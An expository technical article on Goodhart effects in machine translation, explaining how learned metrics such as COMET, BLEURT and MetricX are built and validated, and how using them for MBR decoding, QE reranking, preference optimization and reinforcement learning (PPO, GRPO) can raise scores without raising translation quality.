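# Goodhart effects when learned metrics are used to decode or train text generation models

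## What learned metrics are and how they become objectives

Machine translation researchers can evaluate a translation by paying people to rate it, which is slow and expensive, or by computing a score with a procedure called a metric. Older metrics are formulas that count the words a translation shares with a human translation of the same sentence. Newer ones, called learned metrics, are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are among the best known learned metrics.

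Developers soon began using learned metrics as objectives as well as measurements. A translation system can generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score, or a developer can train the system to produce output that scores higher. Goodhart effects occur when this optimization keeps raising the score while the quality it is meant to estimate rises less, stops rising or falls.

### One sentence, two kinds of metric

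*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a human translator rendered a Czech sentence as "It was like having felt a draught from a grave." The machine translation differs only in using "draft" for "draught".

A lexical metric counts words or characters in common with this human reference. BLEU, the most widely used, takes the share of the translation's word sequences that also occur in the reference, for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and averages the four shares geometrically (with a penalty for translations that are too short). Here 9 of 10 single words match, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 sequences of four, which comes to about 66 out of 100. Suppose instead that the machine had kept "draught" and turned "grave" into "cave". The shares would be 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7, and the score about 88. So BLEU puts a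 mistranslation far above a difference of spelling, and only because "grave" stands at the end of the sentence, where fewer word sequences pass through it. (BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, where some of this noise washes out.)

A learned metric works on vectors that a language model computes from the text. A model trained on text where "draught" and "draft" appear in similar contexts will give them similar vectors, so the metric can treat replacing one with the other as harmless. MetricX-25 also takes the label "English (United Kingdom)" as part of its input, so it could in principle learn to deduct a little for the American spelling.

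### How COMET works

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built their metric on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had pre-trained on text in many languages. COMET takes the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference, and computes a score in four steps:

1. The encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each token of each text into a vector at every one of its layers.
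2. A pooling step mixes the layers, using weights that training sets, and averages over the tokens. One vector per text remains: $s$ for the source, $h$ for the translation (the "hypothesis") and $r$ for the reference.
3. COMET joins these into one long vector, $[h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|]$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The products and differences bring out where the translation departs from the source and the reference.
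4. A small feed-forward network, the regression head, maps the long vector to a single number.

Training adjusts the head and the encoder to minimize the mean squared error between that number, $\hat y$, and the score $y$ that a human gave the same translation:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

This formula has no term for meaning or grammar. The network learns whatever helps it predict the ratings of the translations that people happened to rate, and some of that has little to do with the text being scored. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained COMET after deleting the lowest-rated quarter of its English–German examples. The average score of an unchanged set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

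The other metrics are variations on this design. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), developed at Google, leaves out the source and feeds the reference and the translation together into a language model. Because human ratings were scarce, the team first trained it on about 6.5 million artificial variants of Wikipedia sentences. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) also marks the spans of the translation that contain errors and grades their severity. MetricX, another Google metric, predicts an error score, so lower is better. *MetricX-24* (2024) has a scale from 0 to 25, while MetricX-25 uses a newer language model, Gemma 3, and removes the upper limit. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) is built on the COMET framework but doesn't use a reference. It is a quality estimation (QE) metric, one that scores a translation from the source alone, so it can score live output,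 for which no human translation exists.

### The human ratings behind the scores

Most of the ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organizers have people rate the systems that enter its competitions. WMT has used three rating protocols, and a metric reflects the tendencies of whichever one supplied its training data.

In Direct Assessment (DA), a rater moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well a translation preserves the meaning. The organizers usually standardize each rater's scores, since some people are harsher than others. Most of the raters are not experts. DA is cheap enough to use for many language pairs, and Juraska and colleagues count nearly 50 in WMT's DA data from 2015 to 2023.

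In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained raters, usually professional translators, instead highlight each error and label its type and severity, and a formula adds up the weighted errors. WMT's version comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which assigns 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor style errors scores 7, and a perfect one scores 0. These weights are partly a convention. The team tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it best balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart.

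The choice of rating protocol can greatly change how systems rank. Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate ten English–German systems from WMT 2020, counting three human translators as systems. The humans took the first three places, though one of them had come last in WMT's original ratings.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two. The rater marks errors as major or minor, without naming their type, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In an example from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb for entering data, and the rater gave the translation 70. ESA ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's MQM ratings. Repeating MQM with new raters gave the same percentage but took longer.

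In that repeat, the professionals whom Kocmi and colleagues hired marked 0.53 errors per segment, whereas WMT's MQM raters had marked 3.37. The team attributes the difference mainly to the different pool of raters. A learned metric therefore approximates the judgment of particular people under particular instructions, and that judgment itself only approximates quality.

### What it means for a metric to agree with raters

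Developers justify a metric by its agreement with human ratings, which they measure at two levels. Segment-level agreement measures whether the better-rated of two translations of the same sentence or paragraph also gets the better metric score. System-level agreement measures whether the metric's average scores over a whole test set rank competing systems in the same order as the average human ratings.

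Segment-level agreement is modest. Rei and colleagues used a version of Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}},$$

where a pair is concordant if the metric gives the higher score to the translation that people rated higher. From English into German, the COMET model that they trained on MQM ratings reached 0.398 and BLEU 0.248. In plainer terms COMET ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and BLEU about 62%. And these were the easy pairs, because WMT's organizers had dropped every pair whose ratings lay within 25 points of each other.

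System-level agreement is usually much higher, since errors on single sentences partly cancel out in an average. The main version of MetricX-25 reaches 55.5% pairwise accuracy on English–German segments and 85.8% on systems. The two accuracy formulas differ, particularly in how they treat ties and near-ties, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. An optimizer benefits little from the averaging because it picks or reinforces translations one at a time, and so it depends on the weaker segment-level agreement.

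Both kinds also depend on which translations are in the test. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recomputed the system-level correlations of WMT 2019 after removing outliers, systems of far better or worse quality than the rest. For English–German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97 over all 22 systems to 0.81 without two outliers. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so almost all of it had come from those two systems. Calling a metric "90% accurate" therefore means little without saying which translations it was tested on.

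### Three uses of a score, in order of pressure

Guerreiro and colleagues list several uses of sentence-level scores, including comparing systems, helping a system generate text, and providing a reward in training. These uses differ in how strongly they optimize for the metric.

Reporting results puts the least optimization pressure on a metric. A team builds a system, translates a test set and publishes the average score. Mathur and colleagues point out that there is some selection even here, because researchers choose architectures and decide what to publish partly by metric scores. But they choose among a limited number of whole systems, each built to translate well.

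Using a metric to choose among finished outputs applies more optimization pressure. The system samples, say, a hundred candidate translations of each sentence, and the user receives the one that scores best on the metric. A QE metric can score the candidates directly, while minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares each candidate with the others in place of the missing reference. Either way, any candidate that the metric overrates has a good chance of being chosen. The harm is limited because the translation model hasn't changed, so the chosen candidate is still something it would have produced with some probability.

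Changing the model's weights removes that limit. In reinforcement learning, the model samples translations, the metric scores them, and an update makes high-scoring translations more probable. After many rounds, the model can produce text that the original model would almost never have produced, and that may be unlike anything in the ratings used to train the metric. Preference optimization has a similar effect, but it trains the model on pairs of outputs in which the metric has scored one higher than the other.

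A metric in this last role acts as a reward model, the component that supplies the training signal when developers tune large language models by reinforcement learning. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models are largely the same thing under different names. He gives BLEURT as an example. Its developers published it as a metric in 2020, WMT tested it against human ratings, and by 2021 researchers were trying it as a reward.

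Researchers had a decent reason to optimize for learned metrics. They had earlier trained models on lexical metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, and by Gehrmann's account the models learned to produce the right words in text that wasn't fluent. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem significantly. Learned metrics are probably better targets than lexical ones, but that doesn't establish how much they can be optimized before they become unreliable.

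### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is a general warning from economics that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006, repeating the original form). The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in a 1975 paper, which he later reprinted as a chapter, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The paper was about the trouble Britain's monetary authorities had with an approach they adopted in 1971.

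The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities. Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin.

For learned metrics, Goodhart's own version is the more useful of the two because it specifies that an observed regularity breaks down. Let $M(y)$ be the metric's score for an output $y$, and $Q(y)$ its quality as careful human raters would judge it. The observed regularity is that $M$ and $Q$ correlate over the outputs of ordinary translation systems, which are the outputs WMT's raters have rated. Decoding or training with the metric produces a different population of outputs, selected for high $M$, and the correlation need not hold there.

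"Need not" is rightly weaker than Strathern's sentence, because optimizing the metric still improves the translations if $M$ and $Q$ remain even weakly correlated in the selected population. How much and how soon $M$ and $Q$ diverge depends on the metric, the optimizer and the amount of optimization pressure.

A learned metric can give a high score to a bad translation. Zouhar and colleagues took an online system's Russian translations, which a 2022 version of COMET scored at 0.853 on average, and replaced them with the same system's Ukrainian translations. These are close to useless to a reader who asked for Russian, but they scored 0.797, while fluent but unrelated Russian sentences scored 0.463. COMET's training data consists mostly of genuine attempts at the right language, so the network had few rated examples from which to learn that the wrong language is a failure. Zouhar and colleagues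 constructed these texts by hand, so the test does not show whether an optimizer that starts from a competent translation model would ever produce anything similar.

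## Choosing translations with a metric at decoding time

Given a source sentence $x$, a neural translation model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a translation $y$ gives $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the whole translation. A decoding method then picks one $y$. For years nearly everyone aimed for the most probable translation. There are too many possible sequences to search them all, so systems approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps the few most probable partial translations (often four or five) and returns the most probable finished one.

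### Why the most probable translation is often a bad one

A wider beam finds more probable translations, but the translations get worse once the beam is wide, and the most probable output is often the empty string. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that the problem is at least partly the search for the most probable translation, rather than the models. They sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence. For news between English and German, the distinct translations among the 1,000 covered less than 10% of the total probability on average, and all 1,000 were different for more than 40% of the sentences.

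In a distribution this flat, the empty string can be the most probable output and still be rare, because the very many acceptable wordings of a sentence divide the probability among themselves, while an empty translation has only one form. When the empty string appeared among the 1,000 samples at all, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

The samples were close to human translations in length and word frequencies, whereas beam search output was usually too short. But a single random sample is a worse translation than the beam search output, so Eikema and Aziz proposed using the whole set of samples with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which researchers had used earlier in speech recognition and pre-neural machine translation.

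### Deriving MBR decoding

MBR decoding starts from a utility $u(h, r)$, the value of outputting $h$ when $r$ is the right translation. Any metric that compares a translation with a reference can serve, and the one a developer picks is the utility metric. If we knew how likely a human translator was to write each $r$, we would choose the $h$ with the highest expected utility:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{r} p_{\text{human}}(r \mid x)\, u(h, r)$$

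We don't know $p_{\text{human}}$, so the translation model's own distribution takes its place. This is reasonable only if the model's translations are good on the whole. The sum runs over infinitely many sequences, so an average over $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the model replaces it. Each sample then acts as a pseudo-reference, standing in for the human reference. Finally, we can't try every $h$ either, so the same $N$ samples double as the candidates:

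$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, y_j)$$

Choosing the most probable translation is a special case of maximizing expected utility. If $u$ is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of $h$ under the model is its probability. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, use this to show that the traditional rule is odd because it gives no credit to a paraphrase.

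Here is an invented example with four candidates. A, B and C word the sentence in similar ways, and D departs from them.

| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.733 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.783 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | 0.55 | 0.733 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | 0.550 |

(The averages leave out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to every row if identical texts always score 1.) B is chosen because it is closest to the rest, even if D is the most probable of the four. The model's probabilities affect the choice only through how often each translation appears in the pool. If the model had produced D three times in a pool of six, each copy of D would have matched the other two, and D would have been chosen with an average of 0.73 to B's 0.71.

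### QE reranking and the cost of comparing

Since a QE metric needs no reference, it needs no pseudo-references either. QE reranking scores each candidate against the source and keeps the best:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \mathrm{QE}(x, h)$$

This takes $N$ metric calls, while MBR decoding takes about $N^2$ because it scores every candidate against every pseudo-reference. With 100 samples, that is 100 calls versus 10,000. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) used 1,024 samples with BLEURT, or more than a million pairs per source sentence. They call MBR decoding in this form impractical for most uses.

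In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) could run COMET's large encoder once per text and repeat only the small regression head for every pair. This is possible because COMET encodes each text separately, but BLEURT doesn't allow it.

Decoding also needs fewer metric calls if the same samples don't have to serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. The pseudo-references are used to estimate an average, which changes little once there are enough of them, whereas adding candidates continues to raise the chance of finding a better one. Eikema and Aziz (2021) compared using 405 samples in both roles, which takes 164,025 calls, with scoring 1,005 candidates against 100 pseudo-references, which takes 100,500. The second method scored higher for all three language pairs on the metric that was also the utility.

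Two-step schemes use a QE metric to discard most candidates, then apply MBR decoding to the rest. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the remaining candidates should be better on average, so they also make better pseudo-references. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tried this with 128 samples. Keeping 32 of them takes 128 QE calls and 1,024 comparisons, instead of 16,384 comparisons for the full set. Tomani and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, trained the translation model to predict the quality of its own output and filtered candidates by that prediction. They report that this made MBR decoding up to two orders of magnitude faster.

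None of these methods reduces the computation needed to generate the candidates, which can be most of the total when the metric is fast to run. The extra computation may still be worthwhile. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used CometKiwi to rerank output from the Qwen2.5 language models. On several learned metrics, a 14-billion-parameter model with about 8 candidates roughly matched a 72-billion-parameter model with a single translation, using slightly less computation and about a quarter of the memory. Alternatively, a developer can run the search once and train a model on the chosen translations.

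The number of candidates needed varies a lot between sentences. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 for each sentence and measured how quickly the score improved. With 128 candidates, about 60% of the sentences had reached 95% of their total gain, while many others kept improving. The largest gains tended to be on sentences where the translation model spread its probability over many next tokens. In the MBR experiments, COMET was both the utility metric and the measure of the gain, so these results show how much search can raise the score, not necessarily how much the translations improved.

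### How to sample the candidates

The derivation above requires ancestral sampling, which draws each next token from the model's full distribution, because otherwise the average over pseudo-references is a biased estimate of expected utility under the model. The drawback is that the full distribution has a tail of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but are sampled often as a group. In an English–German example from Freitag and colleagues, only five tokens had probabilities of at least 0.02, and the rest together accounted for 21.4% of the probability. A sentence with five positions like that would contain at least one token from the tail about 70% of the time.

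Common remedies cut the tail in a somewhat arbitrary place. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, say 10, whether or not the model has one clear favourite. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens that covers a given share of the probability, and in one case Freitag and colleagues needed almost 400 tokens to cover 90%. Epsilon sampling instead sets a floor $\epsilon$ and draws the next token $w$ with

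$$P(w) \propto \begin{cases} p(w)^{1/\tau} & \text{if } p(w) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p(w)$ is the model's probability for $w$ given the source and the text so far. The temperature $\tau$ leaves the remaining probabilities in proportion at 1 and flattens them above 1.

For a German sentence about a security service monitoring a curfew, MBR decoding with top-k sampling chose a translation in which a guard "keeps watch over the area". The model had given "area" a probability below 0.02, so epsilon sampling with a floor of 0.02 would have kept that translation out of the pool. With this floor and $\tau = 1$, the MBR translations got better MQM scores than those from any other sampling method in all four language directions. Cutting off the tail departs from the theory because it biases the estimate of expected utility, but an unbiased estimate under the model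 is only useful where the model is reliable.

Raising the temperature to 2 produced a more varied pool. From English into German, the BLEURT score of the chosen translations rose from 78.6 to 79.6, but their MQM error score also rose, from 1.04 to 1.26. BLEURT was the utility metric, so the more varied pool gave the optimizer more translations that BLEURT overrated. Sampling settings therefore affect how strongly decoding optimizes the metric, even with the same number of candidates.

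### Where each method is exposed

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) showed early on that translations chosen by MBR decoding inherit the biases of the utility metric. It used lexical metrics, whose biases are easy to work out from their formulas. On single sentences, BLEU is known to favour short translations despite penalising them. chrF, which compares character sequences, has a setting that shifts weight between precision (how much of the candidate occurs in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference occurs in the candidate).

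In Azerbaijani-to-English translation, human references averaged 15.5 tokens and random samples from the model averaged 15.2. MBR decoding with BLEU picked translations averaging 14.4 tokens. The average was 13.0 with the chrF variant that favours precision and 15.9 with the one that favours recall. The samples had nearly the right length, so the selection introduced the length bias. Müller and Sennrich tried to remove it by scoring each pair in both directions and taking the harmonic mean, but the translations were still too short on average.

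Earlier work found that the recall-heavy chrF agreed best with human judgments among the chrF variants. Müller and Sennrich note that it isn't necessarily the best utility metric for MBR decoding. A bias towards long translations may do little harm when a metric ranks finished systems, but in MBR decoding it affects the choice of every sentence.

MBR decoding also has a weakness that doesn't depend on any quirk of the metric, because it chooses the candidate that agrees most with the others. If A, B and C in the invented example all misread an ambiguous word and only D gets it right, B still wins. The same mechanism protects against bad candidates when they are in the minority. Müller and Sennrich planted copies of the source sentence in the training data. When copies made up about 10% of the data, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% with MBR decoding.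 This protection presumably fails once most of the samples share the fault.

BLEU, chrF and BLEURT can't correct a misreading shared across the samples, since they don't take the source as input. COMET does, so in principle it could give all the samples with that misreading lower scores. But Amrhein and Sennrich found that MBR decoding with COMET sometimes chose a translation with a wrong year or name even when most samples had it right. They also point out that MBR decoding applies COMET to text unlike its training data. Samples contain errors that are less frequent in the beam search translations COMET was trained on, and pseudo-references replace the human references used in training.

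QE reranking always uses the source, and it can pick a translation that no other sample resembles, which can just as easily be bad as correct. In MBR decoding, a strange candidate has to score well against many pseudo-references to win, whereas in QE reranking a single overestimate is enough. When Fernandes and colleagues reranked with COMET-QE, a reference-free version of COMET, COMET scores rose in all four of their tests and the average human rating fell in all four, though in one case by only 0.01. Tan and colleagues found that reranking translations from English into Icelandic often returned text with words from unrelated languages, such as Chinese, mixed in.

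Filtering by QE before MBR decoding helps if the two metrics make different mistakes, because a bad translation then has to score well on both to be chosen. If they overrate the same kind of error, filtering increases the share of candidates that contain it, and MBR decoding can then favor the error because many candidates share it. This is a real risk with pairs such as MetricX and its QE version, which Kovacs and colleagues included among their combinations. MetricX gave better scores to translations chosen with MetricX-QE than to those chosen with any other single metric except MetricX itself.

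## Training translation models on metric scores

MBR decoding and QE reranking repeat their search for every sentence. Training a model on metric scores moves most of that computation into a single training run. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, timed both approaches on an English–German test set of 2,999 sentences. MBR decoding with COMET took 212 minutes. A model they trained with COMET as its reward took 5 minutes, after 288 minutes of training. At those speeds, training a model and translating with it takes less total time than MBR decoding for more than about 4,200 sentences.

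Ordinary training uses no metric. It adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over pairs of a source sentence $x$ and a human translation $y$, which makes the human's wording more probable. Developers call it supervised fine-tuning when they apply it to a model that can already translate.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen translation

The simplest way to bring in a metric is to keep this objective and replace the human translation with the candidate selected by MBR decoding or QE reranking. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) took candidates either from the model itself or from a stronger language model acting as a teacher. A model trained on its own selected candidates learns to produce in one pass what it could previously find only by searching. They report that this clearly improved on the base model, and that fine-tuning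 on the teacher's translations beat fine-tuning on human ones. The method needs only source sentences, so developers can use untranslated text.

This kind of training uses the metric only to select the highest-scoring candidate. The model doesn't learn which candidates were rejected or how much lower they scored.

### Preference optimization

Preference optimization also uses a candidate that lost. For each source sentence the metric picks out a chosen translation $y^c$ and a rejected one $y^r$, and training widens the gap between their probabilities. In direct preference optimization (DPO) the loss for one pair is

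$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{p_0(y^c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^r \mid x)}{p_0(y^r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen translation gains on the rejected one, relative to where each of them started. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) applied this to pairs of the model's own outputs that MBR decoding had ranked. It reports that the trained model, using plain beam search, matched the quality that the original model reached with MBR decoding.

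Xu and colleagues' *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), or CPO, drops the starting model from the formula, which saves computation, and adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen translation:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{p_\theta(y^r \mid x)}\right) - \log p_\theta(y^c \mid x)$$

The first term depends only on the ratio of the two translations' probabilities, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected translation's probability falls faster. The second term counteracts this. Neither loss includes the metric's scores, so a pair whose scores differ by a thousandth of a point counts as much as a pair with one good and one terrible translation.

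The source of the candidates matters a great deal. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, trained ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on about 20,000 source sentences. Following Xu and colleagues, they gave each sentence three candidate translations: ALMA's own, GPT-4's and the human reference. They marked the candidate with the best metric score as chosen and the one with the worst as rejected. They tried CometKiwi, chrF and the QE version of xCOMET as the metric, and judged the results mainly with the same three metrics, without human ratings.

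When xCOMET-QE ranked the preference pairs, CPO raised the xCOMET-QE score for translations out of English from 91.91 to 92.75, while fine-tuning on only the chosen translations raised it to 92.38. CPO also raised CometKiwi from 81.17 to 83.60, but it lowered chrF from 49.49 to 47.69, whereas fine-tuning raised chrF to 50.28. The rise in CometKiwi is weak evidence that the translations improved, because learned metrics tend to share training data. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give the same reason for why the two metrics moved together.

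When chrF ranked the pairs, CPO lowered chrF to 42.50 for translations out of English and from 58.53 to 45.32 for translations into English. A human reference matches itself perfectly, so it was the chosen translation in every pair. Presumably the model could then reduce the loss by learning any feature that distinguishes human translations from machine ones, even one unrelated to quality. After the team removed the references from the pool, training on chrF pairs raised chrF to 51.11 out of English, and training on xCOMET-QE pairs no longer lowered chrF.

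Pairs made entirely from ALMA's own outputs also worked well. The best method sampled 50 translations of each sentence and paired a chosen one, which xCOMET-QE scored about 5% above ALMA's usual output, with a rejected one that scored about 10% below it. This gave the highest xCOMET-QE score for translation out of English, 92.87, and lowered chrF by only 0.4 points.

### Minimum risk training and policy gradients

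Other methods put the score itself into the objective. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) minimizes the expected loss of the model's translations. Let $\Delta(\tilde y, y)$ be the loss of an output $\tilde y$ given the human reference $y$. As in MBR decoding, a small set of samples $S$ stands in for all possible outputs, and the method rescales the probabilities within it. In the form that *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives, the risk for one sentence is

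$$\sum_{\tilde y \in S} \tilde P(\tilde y)\, \Delta(\tilde y, y), \qquad \tilde P(\tilde y) = \frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

*Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 samples, an $\alpha$ of 0.005 and a loss of 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. This $\alpha$ is so small that the samples count almost equally. A translation 1,000 times as probable as another gets only 3.5% more weight.

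Differentiating the risk gives

$$\alpha \sum_{\tilde y \in S} \tilde P(\tilde y)\,\big(\Delta(\tilde y, y) - \bar\Delta\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the weighted average loss of the samples. A training step therefore makes an output more probable if it beats that average, even when all the samples are bad. The gradient runs through the model's probabilities and never through the metric, so any metric will do, including a large neural network. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) relies on this to train translation models on automatic metrics.

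Policy gradient methods treat the same problem as reinforcement learning. The metric's score is a reward $R$, and the aim is to maximize its expected value over the model's own translations. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of that expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tilde y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)\big]$$

The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a translation, scores it and changes its log-probability in proportion to the score. Individual updates are very noisy. If all scores are positive, even a poor translation becomes more probable whenever the model samples it. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average score, removes much of the noise without changing the expected gradient. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, $A$.

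Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also limits the size of each update. With $\rho$ as the ratio of a translation's new probability to its probability at the time of sampling, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a good translation more than 20% more probable brings no further benefit until the next round of sampling.

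### Did the reward produce the early gains?

Most of the early work used BLEU as the reward. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, described training as unstable but reported the best result at the time on a Chinese–English benchmark. Choshen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether gains like this came from the reward at all.

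They could also arise in at least one other way. Without a baseline, updates favor whatever the model samples, and it samples its most probable translations most often. Over a finite run, this can concentrate the distribution on a few outputs even if the reward carries no information, and that may change what beam search returns.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). According to Ramos and colleagues, the reply defended policy gradients as an effective remedy for exposure bias, where a model trained only to continue human text performs badly after making a mistake of its own. This paper, too, used only BLEU as the reward.

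Ramos and colleagues compared BLEU with learned metrics. They first used COMET-QE to select 500,000 of the 4.5 million sentence pairs in an English–German training set, and fine-tuned a T5 model on them. This filtering alone raised COMET from 84.4 to 85.5. They then either trained the model with PPO on BLEU, COMET or COMET-QE, or left the model unchanged and selected from 100 candidate translations per sentence. They evaluated everything with automatic metrics and no human ratings, so their results don't settle whether higher scores meant better translations.

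| English–German system | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on filtered data | 35.45 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| then PPO on BLEU | 35.55 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
| then PPO on COMET | 35.90 | 86.7 | 44.1 | 75.7 |
| then PPO on COMET-QE | 35.96 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuned, then MBR with COMET | 33.58 | 88.0 | 47.9 | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned, then COMET-QE reranking | 31.46 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
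| PPO on COMET-QE, then MBR with COMET | 34.61 | 88.2 | 50.1 | 77.2 |

Of the three PPO runs, the one trained on BLEU had the highest COMET score, and the one trained on COMET-QE had the highest BLEU score. The team concludes that learned metrics give a more useful training signal than BLEU. But the three runs' scores are so similar that the choice of reward seems to have mattered little, as one would expect if much of the gain came from something other than the reward.

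The table also suggests that training doesn't always optimize a metric harder than reranking does. PPO on COMET-QE raised that score by 2.7 points, while reranking raised it by 11.8 but lowered BLEU by 4. From English into French, reranking also lowered BLEURT, from 68.1 to 66.2. The team used beam search to generate outputs during training because sampled ones scored lower. The model may have explored few alternatives as a result, which could partly explain why training raised the score so little.

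### GRPO and very small differences

Most of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same source sentence and compares them with one another. Output $i$, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

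GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective, averages over the group and subtracts a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

If a metric on the MQM scale predicts error scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 for four translations of a sentence, the rewards are −2, −3, −3 and −4. Subtracting their mean (−3) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.71) gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. For another sentence, the rewards are −2.0, −2.1, −2.1 and −2.2. Their mean is −2.1 and their standard deviation is 0.071, so the advantages are the same.

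In MQM points, the best and worst translations in the first group differ by the equivalent of two minor errors. In the second group they differ by the equivalent of two minor punctuation errors, and no current metric matches raters' judgments closely enough to rank translations that differ so little. Normalization can therefore make metric noise as strong a training signal as a real difference in quality. Random noise should largely cancel out over thousands of sentences. A slight but consistent preference, such as for one of two equally good spellings, wouldn't cancel out, because every group that contained both spellings and little other variation would push the model strongly toward the preferred one.

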